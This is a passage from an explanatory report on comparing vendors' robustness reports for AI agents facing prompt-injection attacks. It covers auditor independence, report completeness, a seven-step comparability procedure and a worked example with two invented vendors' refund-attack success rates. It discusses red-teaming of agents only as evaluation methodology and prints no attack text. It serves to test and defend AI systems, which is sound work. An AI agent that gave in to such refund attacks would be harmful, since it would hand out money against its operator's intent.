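The US government also tests models in private. By May 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testing these versions helps assess national security risks, but the results don't show how robust the public product is.

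The centre, since renamed, also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a held-out set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have harmless or harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale has tested about 30 models on it. A buyer could compare those scores much more easily than scores reported separately by 30 developers.

An outside evaluator may not be independent if the vendor chooses and pays it, because it may worry about losing the next contract. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want audits to disclose who selected and funded the auditor, and whether the auditor helped build the system. They also note that internal auditors may know the system better. A reasonable compromise is for the vendor's staff to run all the tests and for an outsider to repeat a random sample of them, under a contract that lets the outsider publish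 whatever it finds.

### Cost, small teams and empty forms

Outside tests and detailed reports cost money, which strains small teams most. NAAIMES acknowledges that it is still an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA, the French evaluation institute, advises evaluators to first establish who will use the result and which findings would change what that person does next. They can then begin with light tests and investigate further if those reveal a problem.

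This advice works better for rejecting an agent than for approving one. If the retailer accepts an attack success rate of at most 2%, and 8 of the first 100 attacks succeed, it can stop testing and reject the agent, because the 95% confidence interval starts at about 3.5%. But if none of the 100 succeeds, the true rate could still be 3%, so the retailer needs a larger test before it buys.

A script can fill in most of a robustness report, because the harness already holds most of what the report needs, including versions, settings, limits, verdicts and traces. People then have to write only the claim, the reasons for leaving out test items, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. Paperwork is a fair objection to long forms that people have to complete by hand. Reuel and colleagues note that such forms duplicate work and that few teams have adopted them.

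A more serious objection is that a vendor can fill in every field and still run a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard addresses the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, and ISED warns that rigid formats can encourage gaming. PIGuard's 95.1% detection rate would be misleading even in a flawless report, but a reader could find out why. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rank reports by completeness, but it doesn't justify publishing less.

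### A procedure with three verdicts

Whether two results are comparable depends on the question. A buyer can work through the following steps.

1. Write down the question, such as "Which of these agents, as sold today, resists these attacks better?"
2. Check that both reports cover the systems in the question. If a vendor has since changed its agent in a way that calls for a new test, the old result doesn't answer the question.
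3. Check that both rates count the same thing. If the definitions of success differ, grade the saved traces again under one definition. If the attempt budgets differ, calculate what each rate implies for the other budget.
4. List every other difference in the test items, attacker, harness, safeguards and grader.
5. Remove each difference if possible, by rerunning a test or using only the items that both tests share. If that is impossible, work out the largest effect the difference could have.
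6. Check that someone has read enough traces to limit the number of faulty runs, especially in the report with the lower attack success rate.
7. Add the margin for chance and choose a verdict.

The results are comparable if no remaining difference between the tests could matter. If some differences remain but evidence shows how large their effect could be, the results are comparable within that range, which the buyer should write down. The results are not comparable if even one important difference has an effect with no known limit.

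Even when two results can be compared, they may not show which model is better. In an example from ISED, one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87, and their confidence intervals overlap. The gap is 4 points with a margin of error of about ±10, so either model could be better. Calculating the margin for the gap is safer than checking whether the intervals overlap. With scores of 75 and 87, the intervals still overlap, but the 12-point gap is larger than its margin of about 11.

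### Two reports for one buyer

Suppose the retailer is considering agents from two other invented vendors, Alder and Birch. Both vendors tested their agents against version 1.2 of the same public refund attacks, with one attempt per attack and the same database check.

| | Alder's report | Birch's report |
|---|---|---|
| Model | June snapshot, still in use | September snapshot, since replaced by a November one |
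| Attacks | All 500 | 460, with no list of the 40 left out |
| Successful attacks | 45 (9.0%) | 9 (2.0%) |
| Traces | Complete | None, only verdicts |

Birch's agent may not be more robust than Alder's, despite its much lower reported attack success rate. If all 40 missing attacks had succeeded, its rate on the full set would be 9.8%, which is higher than Alder's. The retailer can't compare the agents on the other 460 attacks alone, because it doesn't know which ones they were. Without traces, it also can't tell how many of the 451 blocked attacks reached Birch's agent with the refund tool working. And nobody has tested the agent that Birch now sells. If the missing attacks were the only problem, the results would be comparable within stated bounds, though with no clear winner. But the other two problems could change Birch's rate by an unknown amount, so the results are not comparable.

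Birch then tests its current agent. The same 40 attacks crash its harness, but this time Birch lists them and keeps all the traces. Of the 460 attacks that run, 11 succeed (2.4%). Alder's results for each attack show that 40 of its 45 successes were among the same 460, a rate of 8.7%.

An independent evaluator reads 186 of Birch's 449 blocked runs, chosen at random, and finds no faults. If the evaluator notices 80% of faults, the formula for reading traces implies, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% of the blocked runs are faulty, which is at most eight. Even if all eight attacks would have succeeded without the faults, Birch's rate would be 19 of 460, or 4.1%. Faults in Alder's blocked runs could only raise Alder's rate and widen the gap. The smallest plausible gap is therefore 4.6 points, with a margin of about ±3.2.

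The results are now comparable within stated bounds, and Birch's agent is more robust against the 460 shared attacks. The retailer can't extend this conclusion to all 500 attacks, because Birch's rate on the full set could be as high as 11.8%. If Birch gets the last 40 attacks to run and both sets of traces pass the same check, the results will be comparable on all 500. They will still cover only these fixed attacks, and they won't show which underlying model is more robust, because the agents have different scaffolds.

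### Minimum and fuller evidence

The table lists the evidence a buyer needs to follow this procedure. A small team that keeps its test records can produce the minimum evidence. The fuller version suits claims about serious harm or comparisons between two closely matched systems.

| Subject | Minimum | Fuller |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | System, behaviour, attacker, conditions and threshold | The result that would refute the claim, registered before the test |
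| System | Snapshot, prompts, safeguards, test dates, and whether this version is on sale | Hashes of every file the vendor controls, and regular drift checks |
| Test items | Version, number, and a list of exclusions with reasons | The result for each item, and a private set for outside testers |
| Counting | Definition of success, attempts per goal, and number of successes | Success rates at several attempt budgets, with margins of error |
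| Grader | Method and version | Error rates for this system, based on human labels |
| Difficulty | Who or what attacked, and the success rate with the defence off | An adaptive test, with the attacker's hours, queries and practice runs |
| Ordinary use | Share of harmless requests completed | Results with reworded requests, tool faults and repeated runs |
| Traces | All traces saved, number read, and faults found | Access for independent evaluators, who choose which traces to read |
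| Other runs | Number of runs, including discarded ones | A public log of all runs, and a signed and timestamped manifest |
| Independence | Who ran the test, who paid, and what the report withholds | An outside rerun, and a statement from a body that saw the withheld details |

A vendor that has not done an item on the list should write "not done" in that row, so the buyer can decide whether to ask for it before signing a contract. If Birch's first report had followed the minimum list, the retailer would have known which 40 attacks were missing and that nobody had saved or read the traces. It could then have asked for the new test straight away.
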